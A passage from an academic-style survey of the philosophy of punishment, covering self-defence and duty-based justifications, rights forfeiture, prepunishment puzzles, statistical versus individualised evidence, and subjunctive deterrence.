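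1. People may protect themselves by setting up these machines and warning everyone about them.
2. Setting up a system of threats and punishments is morally equivalent to setting up the machines.
3. So people may threaten to punish wrongdoers, and the threat violates nobody's rights.
4. If threatening someone with a penalty for a crime did not violate his rights, then imposing the penalty when he commits the crime does not violate them either.

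Farrell explains why the first premise is attractive. The machines make innocent people safer, and the only drawback is that their attackers are more likely to suffer for it. Since nobody has a right to attack innocent people, nobody can complain that doing so has become more dangerous.

On this account, it does not matter that the thief did not cause other people's thefts. The state threatened him to protect people from him, and he stole anyway. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, reports that Quinn would not accept punishing an aggressor solely because it deters others, since he thought this objectionably used the aggressor as a means. Otsuka disagrees, arguing that the right of self-protection Quinn relies on allows a victim to punish for that reason alone. He thinks officials may do so too, on behalf of the people they protect.

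The framed man lived under the same threat as everyone else, but he never did what was supposed to trigger it, so a machine that hanged him would be malfunctioning. A state could instead build a machine that retaliated against a murderer's brother, and it might deter murder very well. But the original machines seemed acceptable because they harm only people who ignore the warning and do wrong themselves, so the argument for them would not apply to this one.

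Farrell thinks the second premise is false. Someone who installs a machine makes one decision, while someone who makes an ordinary threat has to decide again when the threat fails. Suppose two men live alone on an island, and one threatens to kill the other if he attempts murder. The other man attempts it anyway and fails, then has a complete change of heart, and conclusive evidence shows that he will never attack anyone again. A machine would still kill him, but a person would have to choose to kill him when doing so could no longer protect anybody. Farrell thinks that only some belief in retribution could justify that choice.

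Cogley discusses another example that supports the same conclusion. Larry Alexander argued that if a man may move his rose bushes to an island surrounded by sharks, he may also protect them with a moat full of sharks. David Boonin, a critic of all punishment, replied that the self-defence theory must then allow the state to kill people for stealing roses. Cogley answers that building a moat with a clear warning is very different from standing beside it, watching a thief cross the bridge and deciding whether to push him in.

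Farrell therefore requires both a justified threat and a present need to carry it out. Suppose his original principle would allow a victim to imprison her attacker for six months, but she has threatened two years, about what it would take to deter a second attack. Farrell thinks she may impose the two years. The attacker knew about the threat, and by ignoring it he made her choose between carrying it out and losing credibility.

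The attacker can fairly reply that the person who made the threat put herself in this position, because she would not have faced that choice if she had kept quiet. Farrell answers by asking what would happen to an honest person who could make threats but never carry them out. Once somebody ignored one of her threats, nobody would believe the rest. She must either leave innocent people at greater risk or increase the risk to their would-be attackers, and Farrell thinks she is permitted to do the second.

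The thief is also connected with other people's thefts because he has helped to make the law's threats less believable. An unsolved murder makes them less believable too, so officials who cannot catch the murderer may be anxious to hang somebody else. But it was the murderer who ignored the threat, not the person they would hang. Farrell restricts his principle to offenders, and says that a fuller account would have to explain what justifies this restriction. He also allows that it might sometimes be right to threaten an innocent person to deter someone else, and even to carry out the threat, but denies that his principles would justify it.

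### Treating offenders as a group

Phillip Montague applies self-defence to society as a whole. His *Justifying Criminal Punishment as Societal-Defense* (2022) starts from the intuition that harming people is most obviously justified in self-defence against culpable aggression. As Cogley explains the view, the state will allow some people to come to harm whatever it does. If it does not punish crime, the harm will fall on innocent victims, but a system of punishment that deters some crimes will shift some of the harm to offenders. Wrongdoers are the reason somebody has to suffer, so the state may justly direct the harm towards them.

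On this view, a thief need not have caused the thefts that his own sentence prevents. The state chooses between systems, and thieves as a group are responsible for the danger that makes a system necessary. But Golash's example raises a difficulty for this answer. Manson and his cellmate are both murderous, and together they may be responsible for a good deal of danger, yet I still may not kill one to escape the other. Montague needs a reason to treat thieves as a single party when they may never have met.

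Boonin raised a different objection. Suppose the state threatened to punish offenders' children as well as offenders, and this prevented enough crime to spare five other innocent people for every child it harmed. If the point of punishment is to shift harm away from the innocent, the state apparently ought to adopt this policy.

Cogley replies that the principle allows us to move a harm onto the person whose wrongdoing made it inevitable. Its purpose is not to reduce the number of innocent people who suffer. Even if total suffering were the same with and without a system of punishment, the principle would favour the system, because the harm would fall on wrongdoers. Punishing the children would instead move harm from some innocent people to others. In Cogley's analogy, even if Kari may use her gun to defend herself, it does not follow that she may use it to take marijuana from unpleasant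 people and give it to nicer ones.

The ordinary rule against harming people, not the self-defence principle, forbids punishing the innocent. The principle only makes an exception to that rule, and the exception does not cover them. A deterrence theorist who accepts the rule can say that framing someone falls outside the exception. A penal consequentialist accepts the rule only so far as it is useful, so she does not need an exception before she harms someone. The self-defence theory limits deterrence without appealing to desert, but only by adding a principle about how to distribute harm, which does not follow from the aim of preventing as much crime as possible.

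### Crime as pollution

In *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, Bronsther (2018) offers a reason to treat offenders as jointly responsible. He begins with what he calls the Means Problem. The criminal justice system is so costly that it must deter crime to be worth having, but we must not sacrifice people to reduce harms or threats for which they have no responsibility. A deterrent sentence seems to do that, because it makes an offender suffer as a warning to strangers.

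Bronsther's answer depends on how the criminal law protects people. When I park my car in the street, no police officer guards it, so I rely on other people to obey the law against stealing cars. The more people have a settled intention to steal one, the less I can rely on that law, and the more I must spend on locks and insurance. Bronsther calls this general threat "criminality". He compares it to smog, which factories create without meaning to or cooperating. Just as we can hold each factory responsible for its share of the smog, we can hold each thief responsible for his share of criminality.

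From this Bronsther derives two justifications for punishing. The main one is that people must repair the damage they wrongfully do. An offender has made everyone less secure, so the state may use him to make people more secure, in proportion to his contribution. The other applies only to offenders who still intend to commit crimes. The state may use such an offender to reduce a threat to which he is still contributing, just as I may grab one of two men attacking me and use him as a shield against the other.

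The thief did not cause the thefts that his sentence will deter, but he owes a repair, and deterring those thefts is a way to make it. This duty connects him with other people's crimes even in a large city and even if he stole in secret. Basing punishment on the duty also protects the framed man, who may have no intention of breaking the law and so has nothing to repair. Bronsther thinks this would produce a milder penal system than the American one, because longer sentences do not reliably deter more crime.

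But the theory changes what offenders are punished for. Bronsther believes that a past act cannot by itself add to an ongoing threat. A robbery may indicate that more robberies are likely, but so may a newspaper report, and we don't hold the reporter responsible for the risk. (Farrell could reply that an unpunished robbery also encourages other robbers.) For Bronsther, the offender's settled intention contributes to criminality, and the crime is only evidence of that intention. He accepts that if we knew someone had such an intention, we could in principle punish him before he had done anything. But he would never let the state look into people's minds to find out, because then everyone would need protection from the state.

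Suppose a man has been planning burglaries, and a prosecutor frames him for a robbery. He is innocent of the robbery but has contributed to criminality, so Bronsther's theory seems to allow some punishment, although not framing him or sentencing him for someone else's crime. Farrell's principle protects him better if nobody knows about his plans, since a secret plan does not encourage anyone else to attack.

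### Owing protection to a victim

Victor Tadros gives up the idea that the thief must have caused the danger. In his book *The Ends of Harm*, he argues that offenders owe their victims protection from other people as well. Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence lost*, sets out the theory, which Tadros calls the Duty View:

1. It is usually wrong to harm someone as a means to an end.
2. It is permissible if he has an enforceable duty to serve that end at that cost to himself.
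3. Someone who has wronged a victim failed in his duty not to harm her, so he must do the next best thing, which is to protect her from future harm at a proportionate cost.
4. Punishing him protects her by deterring other people.
5. Offenders who cannot protect their own victims must agree to protect one another's, and victims can transfer their right to protection to their families and fellow citizens.
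6. So the state may punish an offender to protect society in general, as long as the cost to him is no greater than his duty requires.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a careless driver runs me over and a week later sees that a branch is about to fall on my head. He did not loosen the branch, but it seems plausible that he should take a bigger risk to save me than a stranger should. A thief may likewise owe his victim protection from thieves he has never heard of. The fifth step is harder to accept, because the offenders never make such an agreement. Tadros thinks the state may make them do what the agreement would have required.

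Alexander (2012), in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?*, objects that rejecting desert leads Tadros to punishments far out of proportion to offenders' culpability. He also thinks Tadros cannot explain punishment for inchoate crimes, such as attempts. A man who tries to shoot a woman and misses, without her ever knowing, is very culpable, but it is less clear what harm he has to make up for.

### Duties that innocent people have

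Tadros presents protection of the innocent as his theory's main advantage over consequentialism. Tomlin argues that the theory protects them less than it appears to. It justifies punishing offenders by showing that they have a duty to suffer, but this does not show that nobody else has one, so the protection depends on what duties innocent people have. A consequentialist could even accept the second step of the argument, because she thinks everyone has a duty to suffer whenever their suffering would do enough good.

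Tadros himself believes that innocent people have some duties to accept harm to save others. If I can save your life and would suffer only a few bruises, I must do it, and other people may force me to. Tomlin imagines terrorists who hate an innocent woman called Ruth and will kill hundreds of people unless the government imprisons her for a month. If Ruth must accept bruises to save one life, she must surely accept a month in prison to save hundreds. On the Duty View, the state may therefore telish her, and officials may frame her if the terrorists insist on a conviction.

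Ruth's case is about giving in to a threat, but the argument also applies to deterrence. Suppose that convicting an innocent man of a minor offence and fining him a small sum would deter several murders. He would have an enforceable duty to pay. The Duty View gives more protection to the man in Carritt's example, since few people think that a stranger has an enforceable duty to be hanged. It therefore forbids the classic case of framing but allows framing an innocent person when the punishment is small and the benefit is very large.

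Tomlin does not mind this, because he thinks it is plausible that the state may punish Ruth. He objects that the Duty View cannot explain what distinguishes her from a guilty prisoner. Suppose that Sarah, a murderer in the next cell, is also serving only a month, because that is enough to prevent an equally serious threat. Both women suffer the same harm to produce the same benefit, and both have a duty to suffer it. Tadros denies that a guilty person's suffering is good, or even less bad than an innocent person's, so a guard who knew the facts would have no reason to regard Ruth's imprisonment as worse than Sarah's.

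Sarah chose to commit a crime, whereas Ruth just happened to attract the terrorists' hatred. Tomlin challenges the idea that this explains the moral difference between them by describing a third prisoner, Beth, who volunteered when the terrorists demanded that some innocent person go to prison. After a week she changes her mind, but the terrorists will attack if the government releases her. Beth now has a duty to stay, and she acquired it by her own choice, more directly than Sarah did, yet hardly anyone would put her in the same moral position as a murderer.

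Tadros has also suggested that Sarah's suffering is just as bad as Ruth's but that we have less reason to care about it, just as a parent may care less about other children than about her own. Tomlin replies that a parent has a special relationship with her child, while the guard may be a stranger to both women. If he should care less about Sarah, she must have lost some kind of standing, and that is hard to explain without reintroducing desert.

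### Forfeiting a right

Tomlin's own solution is that Sarah has forfeited her right not to be punished and Ruth has not. When the state imprisons Ruth to save hundreds of people, it acts permissibly but infringes her right, whereas imprisoning her for no good reason would violate it. Punishing Sarah neither infringes nor violates her right. Other things being equal, it is worse to harm someone who still has a right against the harm, so Ruth's month in prison is worse than Sarah's.

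Views about compensation support this distinction. Once the terrorists have gone, the government should compensate Ruth for her month in prison, but nobody thinks it should compensate Sarah. If both women had simply done their duty, it would be hard to see why only Ruth had a claim.

Ruth now seems to have both a duty to go to prison and a right not to go, and Tadros has written that this makes little sense. Tomlin borrows an example from Jeff McMahan, in which aggressors will destroy the world unless you let them kill you. You may have a duty to let them, but you still have a right not to be killed. Tomlin suggests that Ruth similarly has a duty to let the state infringe her right. Beth raises a further problem because she seems to have given up her right by volunteering, just as Sarah did. Tomlin considers saying that Ruth and Beth lack a right but keep a claim, which they must not press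 until the danger has passed.

Forfeiture correctly distinguishes Sarah from Ruth, but it explains little by itself. We still need to know why Sarah loses this right by committing murder. Without a reason, we have only repeated that we may punish her, which was Bennett's complaint about desert. The self-defence theories can explain that she loses the right because she wrongfully created a danger or has failed to repair one. Tomlin notes that Farrell and Montague can use forfeiture too, and may need it if they accept that innocent people have duties to rescue others.

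Forfeiture also does not show that a punishment is permissible. Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense* that a culpable attacker forfeits his right against proportionate force even when that force is unnecessary. Breaking his arm when a shout would have stopped him would not violate his rights, but it would still need a justification. This is why Tomlin thinks a theory like Tadros's should say only that offenders forfeit their right against useful punishment.

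### Harm to the offender's family

Imprisoning a burglar harms the burglar's children, who have not created any danger, forfeited any right or wronged anyone they must now protect. If the state may harm only people who helped to create a threat, it seems that the state may imprison almost nobody who has a family.

The usual answer is that the state does not intend to harm a burglar's children when it imprisons him. Cogley draws a similar distinction between punishment and quarantine. A quarantine works just as well if the patients are comfortable, but a deterrent sentence works because it is unpleasant. By this test, the state intends the burglar's suffering but not his children's, since his sentence would deter other burglars just as well if the children were happy with their grandmother. Boonin's scheme for punishing children is different because it would fail if the children did not suffer.

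The test is less clear than it looks. Some parents obey the law because they fear what their imprisonment would do to their children. If a legislature refuses to pay for family visits because visits would make prison less frightening, it is relying on the children's unhappiness to deter their parents, and it can no longer claim that it merely foresees that unhappiness.

Even where the harm is only foreseen, the father's guilt does not justify it. Suppose Kari can stop Chris's attack by shooting at him, but a child is standing behind him. The attack makes only Chris a fair target. Kari has to consider separately whether the danger to the child is too great, and she should use another method if she can. A limit on intended harm does not help her decide this, nor does it help a judge decide whether the harm to the burglar's children is acceptable. If a fine would deter burglary as well as a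 year in prison, the requirement that harm be necessary means the judge should choose the fine. If only prison would work, the judge has to weigh the children's loss against the burglaries that prison would prevent, much as a utilitarian would.

Tomlin's treatment of Ruth suggests that the state may also owe these children something afterwards. A child probably has no right that her father stay out of prison, so the state might not infringe her rights by imprisoning him. But she suffers so that other people will be safer, and she did nothing to make them unsafe. That seems a good reason for the people who benefit to pay for her support.

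## Requiring that the crime cause the verdict

Self-defence theories rely on a causal link between an offender and a danger. Sorensen (2006), in *Future law*, argued instead that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only if it helped to cause that verdict. This rule seems to protect the framed man, since nothing he did led to his conviction. But Sorensen was mainly trying to explain what would be wrong with prepunishment, which some philosophers would accept if we could predict crimes well enough.

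### A speeding fine paid in advance

The philosopher Christopher New started the debate in 1992 with a story quoted in Tomlin's *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (2015). Algy intends to break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning on a remote Alaskan road that has radar but no patrols. Ben, a traffic policeman, knows that Algy will do it. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine before he speeds if Ben issues the summons today. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and never pay. According to Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben writes a ticket dated tomorrow, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it. The next morning Algy speeds as planned.

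New saw nothing wrong with this. He suggested that "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" may prevent us from practising prepunishment, meaning that we seldom know enough about the future.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) discusses some objections that New considered. One is that Ben is actually punishing Algy for planning to speed. New replied that we can suppose the fine is the usual one for speeding, and that Algy's record lists speeding as the offence. Another objection is that nobody can know what Algy will do tomorrow. But courts are not certain about the past either, and need only proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Algy's driving history and his announcement may provide. A retributivist might also object that Algy has not yet upset any moral balance that a fine could restore. New compared him to someone buying a television, who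 can pay before or after delivery as long as the account balances in the end.

On this view the crime still has to happen. If Ben locked Algy up all the next day to keep him off the road, there would be no speeding to balance the punishment. New's argument therefore does not support the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people to stop them from committing murders.

Ben's fine seems harmless partly because Algy offers to pay it, which makes it look like a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, changes the story to avoid this. In his version, Ben arrests Algy against his will and locks him up for a night, knowing that Algy will speed after his release and that nobody will be able to justifiably punish him then.

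### Whether the speeder is still innocent

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that prepunishment is wrong for the same reason as punishing the innocent. Until 10.31 Algy can still decide not to speed. Smilansky called this a "window of moral opportunity" and argued that Ben fails to respect Algy as a moral agent by punishing him while it is open.

New answered that if Ben knows what Algy will decide, he respects Algy's capacity to choose by acknowledging how Algy will use it, and that waiting would be an empty gesture. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) reports that New also pointed out that we punish companies, which do not have the same kind of agency as people. He also compared punishment with reward. If the Japanese government had given kamikaze pilots their honours before they flew, we might disapprove of the missions, but the timing would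 not seem incoherent. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that we usually need better reasons to harm people than to benefit them, so the comparison may not justify punishing people early.

Following New, Kaiserman argues that it is unclear what "innocent" means here. If it means never committing the crime, Algy is not innocent. If it means having a blameless state of mind now, Algy is still not innocent, because he already intends to speed. A thoroughly reformed murderer, however, might be innocent in that sense. Algy is innocent only in the sense that he has not committed the crime yet. Smilansky still has to explain why that matters, because New's question was whether we may punish people who are innocent in this sense.

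The usual explanation is that people can deserve something only for what they have already done. Kaiserman doubts this. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he leaves, and if he backs out at the last minute, many people would say that he never deserved it. Similarly, a security guard may apologise for searching someone's bag before doing it. On another view, which Kaiserman takes from Shelly Kagan, justice requires only that how well a person's life goes match how good or bad he is over the whole of it. The order of crime and punishment would then not matter.

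The soldier and the guard may show only that we sometimes give people early what they will deserve later. Tomlin similarly distinguishes two ways of defending prepunishment. On the first, a person who will commit a murder tomorrow already deserves punishment today. On the second, he does not deserve it yet, so punishing him creates an injustice that lasts until he commits the murder. Even on the second view, a retributivist might prepunish someone who would otherwise never be punished.

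Kaiserman also asks why it should matter that Algy can still refrain. Suppose a man who sped yesterday owns a time machine. He could go back and burn his car before he drove it, but he never will. Nobody would say this ability makes it wrong to fine him. So if Ben knows Algy will not use his ability to refrain, it is hard to see why that ability should protect Algy from punishment.

This reply works if Smilansky meant that the mere possibility of avoiding a crime makes someone innocent. But he might instead have meant that a person's own conduct should determine whether the state punishes him. Algy's driving determines this if Ben fines him after the event, but if Ben locks him up the day before, Ben's prediction determines it, even if the prediction is correct. Sorensen's theory treats this difference as causal.

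### Verdicts and their causes

Sorensen, quoted by Kaiserman, held that "a crime justifies a verdict only by being a cause of that verdict". Causes come before their effects, so on this view a court cannot justifiably convict Algy today of speeding tomorrow, however sure it is that he will speed. Sorensen illustrates the problem with the King's Messenger in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who is already in prison, although his trial does not begin until next Wednesday and his crime comes last.

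The rule applies to the verdict, not the penalty. Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, agrees with Sorensen that something is prepunishment if the decision to punish comes before the crime. Suppose a man spends six months in jail awaiting trial, and the court then counts this towards a sentence of one year. He served half his sentence before the verdict, but his crime came before both the detention and the verdict. Philosophical Disquisitions calls it odd that a later verdict can turn earlier detention into punishment. If the court had acquitted the man, he could have said that nobody had punished him.

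Sorensen also imagines a murderer, Bruno, who escapes after his conviction by travelling in a time machine to a date before the murder. The police follow him and punish him there. By the calendar, his punishment comes before his crime, yet it does not seem unjust. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished external time, the order of dates, from personal time, the order in which a traveller lives through events. In Bruno's personal time the murder comes first, and it caused the verdict. So Sorensen can partly agree with New that dates do not matter in themselves. We object to early verdicts because, without time travel, a crime cannot cause a verdict that comes before it.

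In another of Sorensen's cases, Judge Farsighted sends a woman to prison for an attack that he knows she will commit when she gets out. The verdict causes the crime, because she resents her imprisonment so much that she attacks him once she is free. The police arrest her, but the judge lets her go because she has already served her sentence for this attack.

To explain what has gone wrong, Sorensen appeals to the idea that a claim needs grounds outside itself. Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

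1. A claim is justified only if it is grounded in the thing it is about.
2. A guilty verdict is a claim that it is justifiable to punish someone for a crime.
3. So a guilty verdict is justified only if it is grounded in that crime.
4. A crime grounds a verdict only by causing it.
5. So a guilty verdict is justified only if the crime caused it.

Sorensen supports the first step with a joke. A railway conductor suspects that a young man is using a pass that belongs to one of Colonel Watterson's reporters. The conductor takes him to a passenger he believes is Watterson, who confirms that the young man works for him. When the conductor has gone, the young man begins to thank the passenger and learns that he is not Watterson either, but is using Watterson's pass. The passenger's word proved nothing because nobody had confirmed who he was. "This sentence is false" is defective in a similar way,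 since nothing outside it could settle whether it is true. Judge Farsighted's verdict also depends on itself, because his only reason for convicting the woman is an attack that she commits because he convicts her.

The fourth step is harder to defend. A forecaster who says that it will rain tomorrow relies on today's weather, which will help to cause the rain. Tomorrow's rain makes her claim true, but it does not cause her to make it. Her forecast still has grounds, and Ben's belief about Algy seems to have the same kind. Sorensen needs a reason why verdicts should be different from forecasts. The case of Judge Farsighted does not supply one, because Ben does not cause Algy to speed. Tomlin suggests a simpler rule, that we should prepunish someone only if he would commit the crime either way. This rule would stop the judge but not Ben.

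Sorensen also allowed that some ungrounded chains of verdicts may be harmless. He imagined an infinite recidivist, a prisoner who gets an extra year each time he tries to escape. If every sentence he has served was for trying to escape from an earlier one, the series has no first crime, but a crime still caused each verdict.

### A punishment that causes its own crime

Kaiserman discusses a case much like Judge Farsighted's, in which Jim jails Rosie for a future assault and she assaults him because she is enraged at being jailed. He agrees that this is absurd but denies that the causal order makes it absurd. In the usual version, Jim can know that Rosie will assault him only if he already knows that he will jail her, so he is trying to decide something he has already settled. Suppose instead that an oracle tells him about the assault without telling him why it happens. He jails Rosie because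 of what the oracle said and later discovers that jailing her caused the assault. Kaiserman finds this tragic but not incoherent. He also finds nothing incoherent about jailing Rosie if she hates Jim so much that she would have assaulted him anyway.

Critics say that Jim has simply provoked her. If Ant locks Dec in his dressing room, expecting Dec to punch him for it, the punch does not justify locking Dec in. Kaiserman replies that calling something provocation assumes that it was wrong, which is the question at issue. He adds that punishment can be right even when it causes crime. Most people would still jail Eric for theft if doing so would lead Ernie to steal but deter ten other people from stealing.

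Eric, however, had already stolen something before anyone decided to jail him. In the oracle story, Rosie could reasonably complain that she would never have hurt anyone if Jim had left her alone. Kaiserman answers this complaint with another time-travel story. Jim jails Rosie for an assault that happened yesterday, which she cannot remember committing. Furious at the injustice, she later invents a time machine, goes back and commits the assault. Kaiserman regards this as an ordinary punishment for a past crime, even though the crime would not have happened without the punishment. It is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to such a story. A deterrence theorist can object more simply that jailing Rosie in the oracle story produced an assault and, as far as we know, prevented nothing.

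### The framed man

Sorensen's rule must be worded carefully to protect the man in Carritt's example. The murders helped cause his conviction, since the officials would not have framed anyone without them. The rule must therefore require that the defendant's own crime cause the verdict. The framed man committed no crime, so his conviction does not meet this requirement.

Worded this way, the rule protects him only because it already requires guilt. A rule that courts may punish only the guilty gives the same result without mentioning causes. Sorensen's rule goes further only when the defendant is guilty. Suppose a prosecutor picks a name from the telephone directory and fabricates evidence against that man, who happens to be the murderer. The verdict is true, but nothing about the murder led the prosecutor to him. The man's crime still helped cause the verdict, since without it the prosecutor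 would have had no reason to frame anybody. To condemn this conviction, Sorensen would have to say that the crime must cause the verdict in the right way, perhaps by causing evidence that points to the person who committed it.

### Ninety-nine prisoners out of a hundred

Philosophers have a more realistic reason to care about how evidence comes about. Suppose a film of a prison yard shows 99 of the 100 prisoners attacking a guard while one stands aside, but nobody can recognise the faces. Officials pick one prisoner at random and charge him. The probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent, which may be higher than in many trials that end in conviction, yet most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence.

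Sorensen used a similar contrast to support his theory. According to Kaiserman, Sorensen thought it would be wrong to convict Alan of murder just because either Alan or Beatrice did it and men have committed 95 per cent of past murders. He thought it would be permissible to convict Alan on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90 per cent of the time, even though Alan's guilt would be less likely than in the first case. Sorensen's explanation was that the murder would have caused the eyewitness's testimony but not the statistics.

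Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, had already proposed a causal explanation. In one of her examples, a taxi swerving across the road forces Mrs Smith to crash. She did not see its colour, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court asks only whether something is more likely than not, so she seems to have proved her case against Red Cab. Most people are uncomfortable with this. Thomson suspected that what they miss is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. She described three such connections:

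- The fact explains the evidence. A witness says the taxi looked red, and it looked red because it was red.
- The evidence explains the fact. Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl.
- Something else explains both. Shortly after Mrs Smith's accident, a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

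Thomson did not object to all statistical evidence. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, the figures are evidence that he intends to discriminate, and that intention would also explain why he rejected a particular applicant. She also didn't think that causally connected evidence is always more reliable, since eyewitnesses are often wrong. She thought it a "very hard question" why such evidence should make us more willing to hold someone liable.

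The prisoners' case fits her account, with a small complication. If the defendant did attack the guard, his conduct is part of why the film shows 99 attackers rather than 98. But nothing in the film distinguishes him from the others, so it would support the same conclusion about every other man in the yard, including the one who stood aside.

Another of Thomson's examples is a problem for Sorensen's rule. Tice and Simonson separately follow Summers on a hunting trip and shoot at him at the same moment. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. Suppose a court convicts Tice of murder because there is a 95 per cent probability that the pellet was his, and that it was in fact his. Then his crime helped cause the verdict, since there would have been no trial if Summers had not died. If any causal link is enough, Sorensen's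 rule allows the conviction it was meant to condemn.

If Sorensen required the crime to cause the evidence that identifies the defendant, his rule would exclude too much. Kaiserman imagines a witness who testifies that, the day before the victim died, the defendant told him she planned to kill someone. The killing did not cause that conversation, yet a court should certainly hear about it and could sometimes convict because of it. Kaiserman's explanation, like Thomson's, is that the defendant's intention caused both what she said and what she did. Algy's intention to speed likewise causes both his call to Ben and his speeding. So a causal requirement loose enough to fit ordinary trials seems to allow prepunishment as well.

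One could combine the two requirements, so that the crime must have left some trace, such as a body, and the evidence against the defendant must be causally connected with his committing it. This would exclude the verdicts against Tice and Algy but still allow the testimony about the killer's plan. But we would need a reason for requiring a trace when we are already sure that the crime will happen.

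Courts already rely on predictions about crimes that never take place. In Greene's example, John drives towards his former wife's house with a gun. His friends have warned detectives, who arrest him on the way, and he goes to jail for attempted murder. For such a conviction, the Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards killing, such as lying in wait. Greene thinks we can plausibly interpret the conviction as punishment for the murder John would have committed, in which case real courts practise prepunishment. The Code supports this interpretation by acquitting people who freely abandon their plans. But we can also interpret the conviction as punishment for what John did. It satisfies Sorensen's rule only on this second interpretation, because a murder that never happens cannot cause a verdict.

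### Whether deterrence gives a reason for the rule

A deterrence theorist has to consider incentives as well as the probability of guilt, and incentives depend on how a court gets its evidence. If she cared only about the probability of guilt, she would have no reason to spare the prisoner in the yard.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two kinds of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. One is the testimony of an eyewitness who is about 70 per cent reliable, and the other is that the company owns about 70 per cent of the buses in the area. They explain the difference between the two by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if we would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have said it was Blue Bus's, but Blue Bus would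 still own about 70 per cent of the buses.

In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they say they insisted from the start that this point about knowledge could not by itself justify the law's practice. A court that wants to protect people has no obvious reason to care about knowledge for its own sake. So they added a practical explanation: evidence that depends on what people do gives them a reason to behave well.

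The prison yard shows how large this effect can be. Suppose officials convict everyone in the yard whenever a film shows at least 95 of the 100 prisoners attacking a guard, and each prisoner values the penalty at −100. A prisoner who sees 98 others attacking will suffer the penalty whether he joins in or not, so the threat gives him no reason to stand aside. Now suppose that officials rely instead on a guard who correctly names 90 per cent of attackers but also names 10 per cent of those who stand aside. Joining in then raises a prisoner's expected penalty by

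$$(0.90 - 0.10) \times 100 = 80.$$

The film would lead officials to punish at most one innocent man if this prisoner joined in, and at most two if he did not. The guard is wrong about individual prisoners far more often, but his evidence deters much better. A deterrence theorist therefore has her own reason to want verdicts that depend on what defendants did, without having to claim that anyone deserves anything.

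This reason supports following Sorensen's rule in general, but not in every case. Secretly framing one man for a real murder does not weaken the threat of punishment, so if incentives were the theorist's only reason to adopt the rule, she could make an exception for him.

Her reason requires only that a person would have escaped the penalty if he had behaved differently, so it does not require causation either. A court can usually ensure this only by waiting for the crime to leave evidence. But if Ben could predict Algy's behavior almost perfectly, he would have left Algy alone if Algy had been going to keep to the speed limit. Algy's penalty would then depend on his choice even though his speeding did not cause it. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene (2021) argues that a threat of this kind would not deter anybody, at least as people have traditionally understood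 deterrence.

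## Requiring that the penalty depend on the person's choice

Benn observed that once somebody has committed a crime, the threat of punishment has failed. A deterrence theorist therefore has to explain why the state should still carry out the threat. This is hardest to explain when the offender is no longer dangerous. Suppose a man has murdered his wife and would never murder anyone else. A court order forbidding him to remarry would protect future wives as well as prison would, and much more cheaply.

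The usual answer is causal: punishing him keeps the threat credible to other people.

Another answer is that people refrain from murder because the state would punish them if they committed it. This is called subjunctive deterrence, after the grammar of sentences like "If I killed my wife, they would send me to prison". It can work even if the state has not yet punished anybody, but a state that lets a particular murderer go is not one that would punish murderers.

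### Robocop and the framed man

*Crime and punishment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, prompted a discussion of subjunctive deterrence. It described a view on which laws should deter crime rather than assign blame. A commenter replied that deterrence requires blame. A deterrent system tries to guarantee in advance that anyone who commits a crime will suffer for it, so it needs some way of deciding whom to punish. Whether the offender will commit more crimes is irrelevant to that guarantee. The poster later added a note accepting part of this argument. According to the note, punishing people whom no threat could deter does not help to deter others, so even a system aimed only at results needs a concept of culpability. This might protect someone who was insane at the time of the crime, but the framed man can respond to threats.

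Another contributor imagined a city that hires Robocop, a robot policeman programmed to shoot anyone who commits a violent crime from now on. Anybody can read his source code. A criminal mastermind reads it and puts his plans on hold. An ordinary hoodlum notices no change until he sees other criminals riddled with bullets. If all the city's criminals were masterminds, Robocop could deter them without firing a shot. He could even have a bug that stopped him from loading his gun, as long as the masterminds missed it. (He resembles the machines in Quinn's argument for the right to punish, which nobody can switch off once a crime has set them going.)

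One critic thought the two kinds of deterrence were two aspects of the same thing. The hoodlum learns from the bullets that Robocop would shoot him too, and the mastermind must once have learned from experience what computer code does. This seems right, but the difference still matters, because only the hoodlum needs to see somebody shot. Past punishments, moreover, deter people only by showing what the state would do next. If the president announced that tax evasion was no longer a crime, earlier prison sentences for it would immediately stop deterring people.

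Framing deters people who learn as the hoodlum does. A mastermind who knew exactly how the police and courts worked would learn from the framed man's hanging only that the police had failed to catch the murderer. His chance of being hanged for a murder would not have risen, and might have fallen if detectives had stopped looking for the culprits. So officials would gain nothing by framing people in a city where everybody was well informed.

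But real cities are not like this, and a false belief can deter even a mastermind, as the bug in Robocop's code shows. To protect the framed man, we would have to require that his penalty actually depend on his own choice, whatever the public believes.

### MegaTech's vaults

A penalty can depend on a choice without giving anyone a reason to choose well. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* illustrates this with an imaginary company, MegaTech, which has laid off its payroll staff and lets employees collect their own salaries from its vaults on Fridays. To prevent theft, MegaTech predicts on Monday which employees would steal on Friday and fires them. Its predictions are reliable enough to count as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

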